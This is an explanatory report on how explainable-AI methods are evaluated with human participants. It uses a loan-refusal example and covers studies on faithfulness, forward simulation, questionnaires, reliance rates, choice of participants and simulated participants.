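| The explanation matches the model | The two-condition rule gives the network's answer on 92 of 100 applications | Nobody |
| People will understand it | The applicant can say what counted against her | Applicants |
| People will decide better | Loan officers approve more borrowers who go on to repay | Loan officers |
| People will find faults | A loan officer notices a late payment entered twice | Loan officers |
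| People can contest the decision | The applicant can tell whether she has grounds for a complaint | Applicants |

Evidence for one claim may provide little support for another. The applicant may understand that her late payments counted against her without knowing that the bank recorded one of them twice. A loan officer may find an explanation so clear and convincing that she stops checking the application and makes worse decisions.

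Some systems don't need an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an early attempt to set rules for evaluating explanations, describes two such cases. In one, a wrong output has no serious consequences. In the other, people have studied the problem and used the system enough to trust it despite its errors. The paper's examples include software that sorts mail by postal code and software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

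They think an explanation is necessary when the designers can't write down everything they want from the system. A bank can state a target for repayments exactly, but "fair" is too abstract to program in full, so somebody has to look at the reasons behind the decisions. This is different from ordinary uncertainty, such as the applicant's 0.71 probability of repaying, which the bank can use in its calculations.

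### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

At the most realistic level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, the target users do their real task. The bank's own loan officers would review applications with and without the network's explanations, and the researchers would count the errors the officers caught. This directly tests whether the explanations help the officers. It is expensive because the officers' time costs money and the researchers have to rule out other causes of any improvement. Experts can instead do only part of the task, such as checking an applicant's details against her documents, which takes less time and makes more of them willing to join. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much a human-written explanation would help at this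 level, so the bank might compare the network's explanation with a note from a senior loan officer.

The middle level, human-grounded evaluation, uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might do a forward simulation, in which they read an invented loan application with an explanation and predict whether the model will approve it. Or they might see a refusal and say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Lay people are cheaper and easier to find than experts, and the researchers can control how hard the task is. This level suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have little time. It is a reasonable substitute for a test on loan applicants, who are mostly lay people, but a poor one for a test on loan officers. Even as a substitute for applicants, the participants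 differ in that they don't need the money.

The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. A program scores the explanation on a formal property, such as the number of conditions in a rule, so the bank might prefer a rule with two conditions to one with six. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level when earlier human tests have already validated that type of model or explanation. They also accept it when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

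Such a score takes somewhat more work than it appears to, because a count of conditions indicates how well people understand a rule only if someone has shown, by testing people, that shorter rules are easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that both of their examples for this level assume someone has already run the human experiments. In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing this assumption. They would treat the value of a property such as brevity or stability as a hypothesis, test on people whether it helps with a particular task, and only then use the score for that task. They still regard the score as a cheaper complement to human tests, not a replacement for them.

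### Does every paper need one?

Suh and colleagues call human testing "the gold standard for explainability claims". Miller and colleagues do not want every XAI paper to include an experiment on people, and they consider studies using a substitute measure valid, especially for methods in early development. But they expect a human test eventually, even for a method based on research into how people explain things to each other.

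Both groups' positions allow research that makes no promise to users, and some authors exempt it explicitly. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods whose authors claim to help stakeholders, but not research on the insides of models meant mainly to advance the science of deep learning. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for scientific discovery. For example, if attribution scores led a chemist to a new rule about which molecules dissolve in water, she could test the rule in her laboratory, and it wouldn't matter whether anyone else found the scores clear.

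Suh and colleagues believe that such cases are a small minority of the field. This is doubtful for machine learning conferences, where mechanistic interpretability is a common topic. However, some papers on it probably promise practical benefits too.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the word "explainable" is already a claim about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and Suh and colleagues cite that definition. By this standard, researchers who call a method explainable should provide evidence from people. But many researchers use the word simply as the name of their field, and readers often can't tell which meaning a researcher intends. Researchers who haven't run a human test can avoid the problem by claiming only that their explanations are faithful.

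### The comparison with drugs

Suh and colleagues point out that a pharmaceutical company would never distribute a new drug based only on biological theory, simulations and tests on mice. They ask why developers can release XAI models for high-risk decisions without testing them on their users.

As with drugs, a plausible mechanism for an explanation isn't evidence of an effect. Many drugs work in mice but fail in people, and an explanation can seem clear to its designer but help nobody else.

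However, this argument applies better to products than to papers. Drug researchers routinely publish studies of cells and mice, and people object only if the researchers tell patients that the drug works. Many of the XAI papers without a human test may be like mouse studies. By the standards of drug research, somebody would have to test those methods on people before putting them to use, but not before publishing them.

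A drug is also the same substance for every patient, whereas an attribution method produces a different explanation for each case and each model. If loan officers caught more errors with SHAP scores, that would be little evidence that radiologists would too, so no single trial could justify approving SHAP for general use. The possible harm also varies widely. A confusing explanation of a film recommendation wastes a few seconds, while one of a refused loan could lead the applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong problem. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence for the loan explanation.

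### Biased participants and small samples

Researchers commonly object that people are biased, or that a representative group is too difficult to assemble. Suh and colleagues answer that AI researchers already measure accuracy on datasets with the same problems. Their examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a set of film reviews and a set of medical exam questions, all of which contain human biases, took a long time to collect and may not match the situation in which a model will be used.

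This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an imperfect sample makes a human test worthless, but a weaker answer to anyone worried about cost. Thousands of teams could download ImageNet and test every new model on it, but a new explanation usually needs new participants, since people who have seen one version have learned from it. As a partial remedy, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested in 2017 creating shared collections of real tasks, such as clinical cases or possible cases of discrimination in lending, linked to experts who had agreed to be paid evaluators.

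Some of the participants' biases also belong in the test. If loan officers tend to accept whatever the computer recommends, the explanation has to work for officers who do that, and an experiment that removed the tendency would mislead the bank. Choosing unrepresentative participants, such as the designer's own colleagues, would still be a flaw in the test.

### Testing models that are interpretable by design

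Some researchers skip the human test because, they argue, people can read the model itself. Formal specifications are a good check on this argument because they are the rules that the AI agent actually follows, and every symbol in them has an exact meaning. An earlier study, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), tested people on specifications written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must or must never happen within a given stretch of time. People misjudged the specifications more than half the time.

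They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such formulas are interpretable, and found no experiment in which anyone but a paper's own authors had interpreted the formulas.

The experiment had 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses these specifications. Each participant saw the map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. To win, blue had to reach the flag, bring it home and avoid the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

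Blue can obey the invented rule "Reach the flag within 20 steps and never stand next to a red player" and still lose, because the rule doesn't require blue to bring the flag home. This is easy to miss because the rule sounds like a way to win.

Each participant judged 30 specifications, some as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would have given about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, above the average.

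Participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Accepting a specification that allows a loss is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan without considering the others.

Participants preferred the English text but did not score significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Those who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Asking these experts only whether they understood the specifications would have produced a misleading answer.

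Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. The task was new to every participant, and even specialists in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. Participants also lost nothing by answering wrongly, whereas they might in a real job. Siu and colleagues therefore don't use their 45% figure to predict how well people would check real robots. But the specifications were also easier than those for real systems. Siu told Foy (2023), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, that none was longer than a paragraph of text, much shorter than the rules of any real system.

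Practice with the game did not solve the problem. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment, with 55 people and a simpler game. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 count also worked on it. Before answering, some participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification to call it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one group, software also checked whether each route obeyed the specification.

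Average accuracy was 65%. Participants now had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have given 50%, and the score can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%. The group with software feedback scored 67%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew no routes 62%. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The two experiments don't show that every readable model will confuse people. Working out whether all plans will win is harder than applying a rule to one case. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, people trained in a related logic did better when they only had to say whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula, though they also had just two answers to choose from. The bank's points scorecard involves both kinds of task. An applicant can easily add up her own points, but an auditor who wants to know whether the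 scorecard ever refuses people it should accept has to think about every possible applicant, so a successful test with applicants wouldn't show that auditors can check the scorecard for wrongful refusals.

### When showing the rule made people worse at finding errors

An experiment on lending gives a more direct reason to test readable models. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Participants imagined applying for credit and accepted or challenged five decisions made by a simple decision tree. Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals.

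One group saw a table of the details that the tree had used, with the importance of each and the average for past applicants. Another group saw the same table plus the exact rule behind the decision. Adding the rule made people less likely to challenge all three wrongful refusals:

| Reason the refusal was wrong | Challenged it without the rule | Challenged it with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lender had entered false data | 95% | 93% |
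| The tree relied on one detail alone | 71% | 59% |
| The tree ignored relevant details | 36% | 31% |

In the second case, the tree refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collection accounts. The rule was entirely faithful to the model, but seeing it made people worse at spotting the error. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and forgot to ask whether the rule was sensible, though their experiment was not designed to confirm this.

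Another group saw the data available to the lender but not how the tree had used it. They caught the most faulty-logic errors (77% and 51%) but were the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

These results need some caution because the false data was the only error that participants could check. In the other two cases, "wrong" meant that the refusal did not match the researchers' prediction of whether the person would miss a payment, and a participant could reasonably think that a lender should worry about debt collection accounts. Still, the bank could not have discovered this effect from its decision tree, however readable the tree was.

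### What official bodies require

The US standards agency NIST comes close to asking for a human test. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose that an explainable system should do four things:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- give explanations that the intended recipients understand;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it works;
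- operate only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Whether a system satisfies the report's second principle, "Meaningful", depends on whether the recipient understands the explanation, so a developer who has shown her explanations to nobody can't really know. Phillips and colleagues list methods that researchers have used, including forward simulation, timed tasks and ratings, but they don't prescribe a test, and they describe the measurement of meaningfulness as ongoing work. The principles are proposals rather than law, and they apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

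Human experts don't reliably meet this standard either. Phillips and colleagues cite research that found most types of explanation forensic scientists give juries about evidence are misleading or easy to misunderstand.

Several laws require organisations to give reasons. Phillips and colleagues name the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. According to *Look before you leap*, an article from CCTA, a trade body for lenders, UK data protection law requires firms to explain the logic of automated decisions in accessible terms and let people challenge them. A firm can have a duty to explain its decisions without having a duty to find out whether customers understand the explanations.

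UK financial firms must, "where appropriate", test communications before sending them to retail customers and monitor their effects afterwards. The FCA (2023) brought this rule into force on 31 July 2023 as part of the Consumer Duty, a set of requirements for how financial firms treat their customers. Belton and colleagues note that the FCA's rules do not directly address whether AI is explainable. But a letter that explains a refused loan is a communication to a customer, so the rule would probably apply to our applicant's letter if her bank were in the UK. It would not apply to an explanation that only the bank's loan officers see.

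The words "where appropriate" give firms wide discretion, and many seem to do little testing of any kind. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's review, lists weak evidence of testing among the areas where firms needed to improve. The review did not tighten the rule. The examples of good practice in the FCA's *Consumer understanding* create no new requirements, and firms don't have to adopt all of them.

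A regulator who wanted a stricter rule would have to define what counts as a test, because if a law only required developers to "evaluate" their explanations, they could comply without showing one to anybody. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, still listed standardised metrics among the field's needs. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, reviewed papers on explainable recommendation systems and found that researchers strongly favoured checking whether a system matched its specifications over checking whether it worked as intended in the real world. It advises policymakers to invest in standards for such evaluations.

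## Choosing what to measure

To test its explanations on its loan officers, the bank could ask them whether the explanations are clear, have them predict what the network will decide, or count how many of the network's mistakes they catch. The same explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the bank needs a measure that matches what it claims about its explanations.

Researchers can evaluate an explanation in three ways. They can score it by computer without participants, ask participants to rate it in a questionnaire, or observe what participants do with it.

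| Family | Measure | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Faithfulness | The explanation matches the model |
| Questionnaire | Ratings of trust, satisfaction or understanding | People trust or like the system, or feel that they understand it |
| Behaviour | Forward simulation | People can predict the model's output |
| Behaviour | Predicting the effect of a changed input | People know what would change the output |
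| Behaviour | Finding model errors | People notice faults of that kind |
| Behaviour | Decision accuracy | People make better decisions |
| Behaviour | Reliance rates | People follow good advice and reject bad advice |

### Scores computed without people

One way to score the faithfulness of a feature attribution is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes. If removing the applicant's debts barely changes the network's estimate of 0.71, the debts can't have mattered as much as the explanation indicates. But the score depends on what replaces the missing value, such as zero debt or average debt.

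Researchers can also create artificial data in which they know which part of the input decides the answer, then measure how much of that part the explanation highlights. But if the model gets its answers in some other way, a faithful explanation would score badly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the same explanation can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

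Another computed property is stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of the Dagstuhl seminar, recommends checking faithfulness and stability before running a user study. This makes sense because someone who understands an unfaithful explanation learns something false about the model. But a computed score can't show how faithful an explanation has to be before people can use it.

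### Predicting what the model will do

To run a forward simulation, the bank could first show its loan officers 20 past applications with the explanations and the network's decisions. It would then show them new applications with only the explanations, and count how many of the network's decisions they predict correctly.

The right answer is the network's decision, even if the officer thinks it is foolish. The explanation must not reveal that decision. An officer who reads "We refused the loan because your debts are high" would score 100% without understanding the network, and so would one who sees an attribution table that ends in 0.71 and knows that the bank requires 0.80.

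A related task, counterfactual simulation, involves a changed input. In the version in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the participant instead must change one detail so that the output changes. This is closer to the applicant's problem, since she wants to know what to do differently.

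The questions shouldn't just repeat the explanation. If the bank told her that debt payments of $1,000 a month would have led to approval, asking her about $1,000 only tests her memory. Asking about $900, or about a higher income with the same debts, would show whether she learned anything more general.

Participants can also predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. If the network usually decides as an experienced loan officer would, the officer can ignore the explanation and still score well. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task in which nobody had relevant experience.

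### An experiment on how faithful explanations need to be

Baer and colleagues wanted to know whether people predict a model's behavior better when its explanations are more faithful. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations only with plainly wrong ones. Other studies had compared several attribution methods, but the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness.

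The team recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A and class B. Each graph was a random wiggle of 200 points, with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added along a stretch of 30 points. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the class, as a feature attribution would. It showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

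The team used a made-up rule in place of a real AI and also made up the graphs, so they knew what a perfect explanation looked like and could worsen it by exact amounts by shifting the highlighted area sideways. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality, in which the highlighted area overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs, learning the simulated AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would average 50% correct.

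| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy without feedback | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants predicted clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Performance dropped another 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, which was statistically significant.

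Reducing the explanations' correctness from 70% to 55% made little difference to participants' accuracy, and the team could rule out a further loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 graphs. They interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which more errors in the explanation hardly matter. A simpler reason may be that participants were already close to guessing at 70%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

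Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all. Even a perfect faithfulness score didn't guarantee that a participant could use the explanation.

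Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. After the test, the team asked everyone what the AI had used to tell the classes apart. Of the 23 good predictors who saw perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly mentioned peaks or valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have learned the right association without being able to put it into words. A loan officer who can predict the network's refusals might likewise give applicants the wrong reasons for them. The opposite mismatch appeared at 85% overlap, where 17 people named the right rule but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 graphs correctly.

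Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI works. With perfect heatmaps, participants who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. Even with perfect heatmaps, ratings were related to performance mainly among people who predicted well, and hardly at all among the rest. At 55% overlap, where average accuracy was barely above chance, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% at 100%.

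These comparisons of ratings and performance were exploratory, and some of the groups were small. If the results hold up, they weaken the case for questionnaires, because researchers rarely know whether a real model's explanations are fully faithful, and so can't tell whether the ratings mean anything.

A developer can't use the experiment to tell whether her own method is faithful enough, because an 85% overlap isn't the same as scoring 85% on a test that removes inputs, and real models follow more complicated rules than the one in the experiment. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment also can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or made people worse at the task.

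### Questionnaires

Ratings are the right measure for claims about feelings. If applicants find a refusal letter cold or confusing, the bank should know, and a prediction task won't reveal it. *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) repeats sensible advice from earlier work to use self-reports for subjective matters and behaviour for objective ones, and ideally to collect both and see whether they agree.

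Ratings become a problem when researchers use them as evidence of understanding. A participant can agree with "I enjoyed the AI agent", a statement from the survey in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), without learning anything about how the agent works.

A more careful questionnaire doesn't solve this. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, started with 60 statements about how predictable a system seems and narrowed them down to six through expert review, interviews and a trial with 200 people. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then asked another 200 people to predict the outputs of a program that judges the sentiment of sentences, and to rate its predictability. The ratings barely correlated with the share of correct predictions (a correlation of 0.05).

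The same changes also affected ratings and predictions differently. Participants who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than those who saw bar charts of the same information, but were no better at predicting it. When Schuff and colleagues added randomness to the program, predictions got worse but the ratings stayed the same.

The ratings were somewhat informative. In an analysis that accounted for trust and several other factors, people who found the program more predictable predicted it somewhat better. Those who trusted it more predicted it worse. Heatmaps also received lower trust ratings than bar charts, so a researcher choosing between the two formats would have picked bar charts based on the trust questionnaire and heatmaps based on the other.

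### Finding the model's errors

To test whether people can find faults, researchers need faults they already know about. The bank could enter a late payment twice in some applications and count how many of these errors its loan officers report. It should include correct applications too, because an officer who reports an error in every application would otherwise get a perfect score.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of skill with a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers, in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built biases into the program's artificial data and gave 70 people, half human resources employees and half job seekers, a dashboard with four measures of fairness. Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group they thought the program treated worst. Forty-two named the right group. Many of the others gave an unclear answer,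 such as "gender" instead of "female".

The team also tested participants' understanding of the dashboard with nine questions, which asked them to recall facts, predict what the system would do, and explain the reasons in their own words. Six of the questions were open because people can guess a multiple-choice answer or recognise one they couldn't have produced. Participants' scores were low, with a median of 43% after they used the dashboard, and did not predict who found the disadvantaged group. The dashboard showed at a glance which groups scored worst, so participants could point to one without knowing what the groups' scores meant.

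Self-rated understanding was also a poor predictor of success. It correlated at 0.26 with tested understanding, but at 0.51 with how familiar participants said they already were with fairness measures. When asked to explain some answers, one overconfident participant wrote "because it is very clear".

The result therefore supports the claim that many people can spot an obvious bias with this dashboard, but it does not show that they could explain the bias or decide what to do about it. If developers want explanations to help them repair a model, Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing how much the model improves when they work with and without explanations. They consider user satisfaction less relevant for that purpose.

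### Decision accuracy and reliance

If the bank claims that its loan officers decide better with explanations, the obvious measure is the share of their final decisions that are right. This is hard to calculate because, as Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank would have to use past loans it granted, which leaves out most of the applicants it is unsure about.

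Even where the right answers are known, accuracy doesn't show how people reached their decisions. To find out, researchers can ask for a decision before the participant sees the AI's advice and another one afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use these two answers to define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong.
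- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their first answer was right.

Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications this way without explanations, then takes a second test with explanations and the same mix of cases. She keeps her answer whenever the network agrees with her.

| Her first answer | Network's advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
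|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 80 |

Without explanations, she adopts 15 of the 20 correct pieces of advice that contradict her (75%) and resists 4 of the 10 wrong ones (40%). With explanations, she adopts 18 of the correct ones (90%) but resists only 2 of the wrong ones (20%). She now catches half as many of the network's errors, but her accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would call the explanations a small success.

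Her accuracy equals the network's own accuracy, plus the network errors she catches, minus the right advice she rejects:

80 + 4 − 5 = 79

80 + 2 − 2 = 80

An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading the application would also score 80%, so the officer with explanations is no more accurate than the network alone. With explanations, she corrects three more of her own mistakes but misses two more of the network's. The bank loses overall if each of the network's missed mistakes costs more than one and a half times as much as each of hers.

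Other single measures would also mislead the bank. Her final decisions match the network's in 91 cases without explanations and in 96 with them, which might look like well-earned trust. The explanations would look excellent if the bank measured only relative AI reliance, and purely harmful if it measured only relative self-reliance. If the bank hadn't recorded her first answers, it would see only that she followed wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases without explanations and in 18 with them. It couldn't tell that in 10 of those cases she would have made the same mistake without the network.

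Together, the two rates show that she has become more willing to follow the network but no better at judging it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its good advice from its bad.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people follow an AI's advice more often. If an AI is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, a person who follows it in a random 70% of cases will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If an explanation persuades her to follow it in 90% of cases, still at random, her accuracy rises to 66%.

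Something like this may have happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about equally often, 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. In an earlier experiment with 274 participants, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

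Schemmer and colleagues report a more favourable result. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with these explanations and 29.6% without, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly, at 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without.

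Schemmer and colleagues' figures are compatible with anything from a fall in self-reliance of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so their conclusion that the participants were not simply following more advice is too confident. Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Many researchers still don't report both rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen for measuring appropriate reliance in some form. Sixteen reported accuracy, but only ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance.

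The rates also have weaknesses. Asking for a first answer can make people stick to it, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs, people don't make a decision before seeing the AI's advice. The rates also leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. In the loan example, this excludes 70 of the 100 applications, including ten where the first answer and the advice are both wrong. An explanation that exposed those mistakes would be especially valuable to the bank.

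An accurate AI also gives people little wrong advice to resist. Schemmer and colleagues got enough errors to measure self-reliance by selecting reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, although their model was right about 86% of reviews overall. As a result, their participants had a much less reliable adviser than real users would have.

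## Choosing participants, comparison groups and sample size

Once the bank has chosen a measure, it has to decide who will take part, what to compare its explanations with and how many people it needs. These choices constrain each other. For example, if the test needs 63 loan officers in each of two groups and the bank has only 40 in total, it may have to settle for detecting only large effects, test each officer under both conditions, or recruit people who aren't loan officers.

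### Target users, lay people and students

Target users are the safest choice, because anyone else may lack knowledge, habits or motives that affect how well an explanation works. An MIT Lincoln Laboratory newsroom article describes developers who overlooked this when they tested tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds. A sighted person who has just put on a blindfold remembers what the screen looks like, but lacks the long practice in using software by sound or touch that someone blind for years usually has. The sighted person may therefore fail with a tool that suits blind people, or succeed with one that doesn't.

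Studies with expert users are often small. The studies listed in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) include one with nine air traffic controllers, one with three machine learning experts and 161 non-experts, and one with 223 members of the general public. Of the 220 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 152 targeted only lay users and 14 targeted only experts in a subject, such as clinicians or lawyers.

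Lay people are suitable participants when the explanation is meant for them, and also in forward simulations where experts could ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason from feature attributions, so they chose topics that few participants would know well, such as the chemistry of wine. Twenty undergraduates thought aloud while predicting an AI's output. Some looked only at which inputs had the highest importance scores and ignored the inputs' values, which is a mistake because an input's importance depends on its value.

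Students are not typical lay people, though, especially when they study computing. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were bachelor's, master's and doctoral students with a general interest in AI research, and 18 of them chose the highest level of familiarity with language models. Earlier research has repeatedly found that people with a technical background respond differently to explanations. This paper reports its participants' background, but in 107 of the 152 studies aimed at lay users (70%), Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had asked whether participants had a technical background.

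To judge whether a result will carry over to its loan officers, the bank can list what the officers know, want and risk that the participants don't. Suppose it recruits adults online to play the part of loan officers. If they can't tell which bars on an attribution chart count against the applicant, the officers may well have the same trouble, since reading the chart takes no knowledge of lending. But if they notice a late payment entered twice, officers with 40 applications to finish by five o'clock could still miss it. The online participants also lose nothing by approving a bad loan, unlike the officers.

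### One team of fraud analysts, two conclusions

Recruiting target users doesn't make a test realistic if the task is artificial. Three professional fraud analysts took part in two experiments on the same kind of work, and the researchers drew opposite conclusions. The analysts reviewed payments to an online shop that a model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), which reports the earlier experiment, concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

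A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the fraud-detection company Feedzai then redesigned the test in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). The team noted that half of the payments in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. They restored the real rate and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Instead of accuracy, they measured the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions, because blocking a genuine $2,000 order costs far more than blocking a $20 one.

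Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that any of three popular attribution methods helped, with 500 payments in each condition. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* reports losses of 9.2% when analysts saw only the model's score, and 9.7%, 10.0% and 11.6% when they also saw explanations. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Since the analysts were the same people as in the earlier experiment, the new conclusion must have come from the changes to the test, or from chance in one of the experiments. The shop can learn a fair amount about these three analysts from 500 payments per condition, but very little about any others.

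The study was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time away from their daily work. The Carnegie Mellon group began its next project, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers, with substitute participants and a simplified task. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that most participants who saw a model's explanations found them helpful, yet made significantly worse matches. Participants did better when the software highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, which explained nothing about the model. The group planned to try the highlighting in more realistic settings. If the bank starts with online participants, it should also move on to more realistic tests.

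### Simulated participants

Some researchers replace the participants with a program. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine learning model to predict the right answer from the information that participants would see, including the explanation. If the model scores no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information that people could use.

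Martin and colleagues tried this on the fraud data and found no significant benefit from any of the explanations, which matched the result of the test on real analysts. This is weak support for the method, because a simulation that could never detect a benefit would have given the same result. The simulation was also no better than the original fraud model at predicting the analysts' decisions on individual payments. Martin and colleagues recommend using it to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to replace the test.

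Language models are a more flexible substitute because they can read the same instructions as a person and answer the same questions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven of them to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. On a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order, the average agreement was 0.65. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88 and the worst 0.31.

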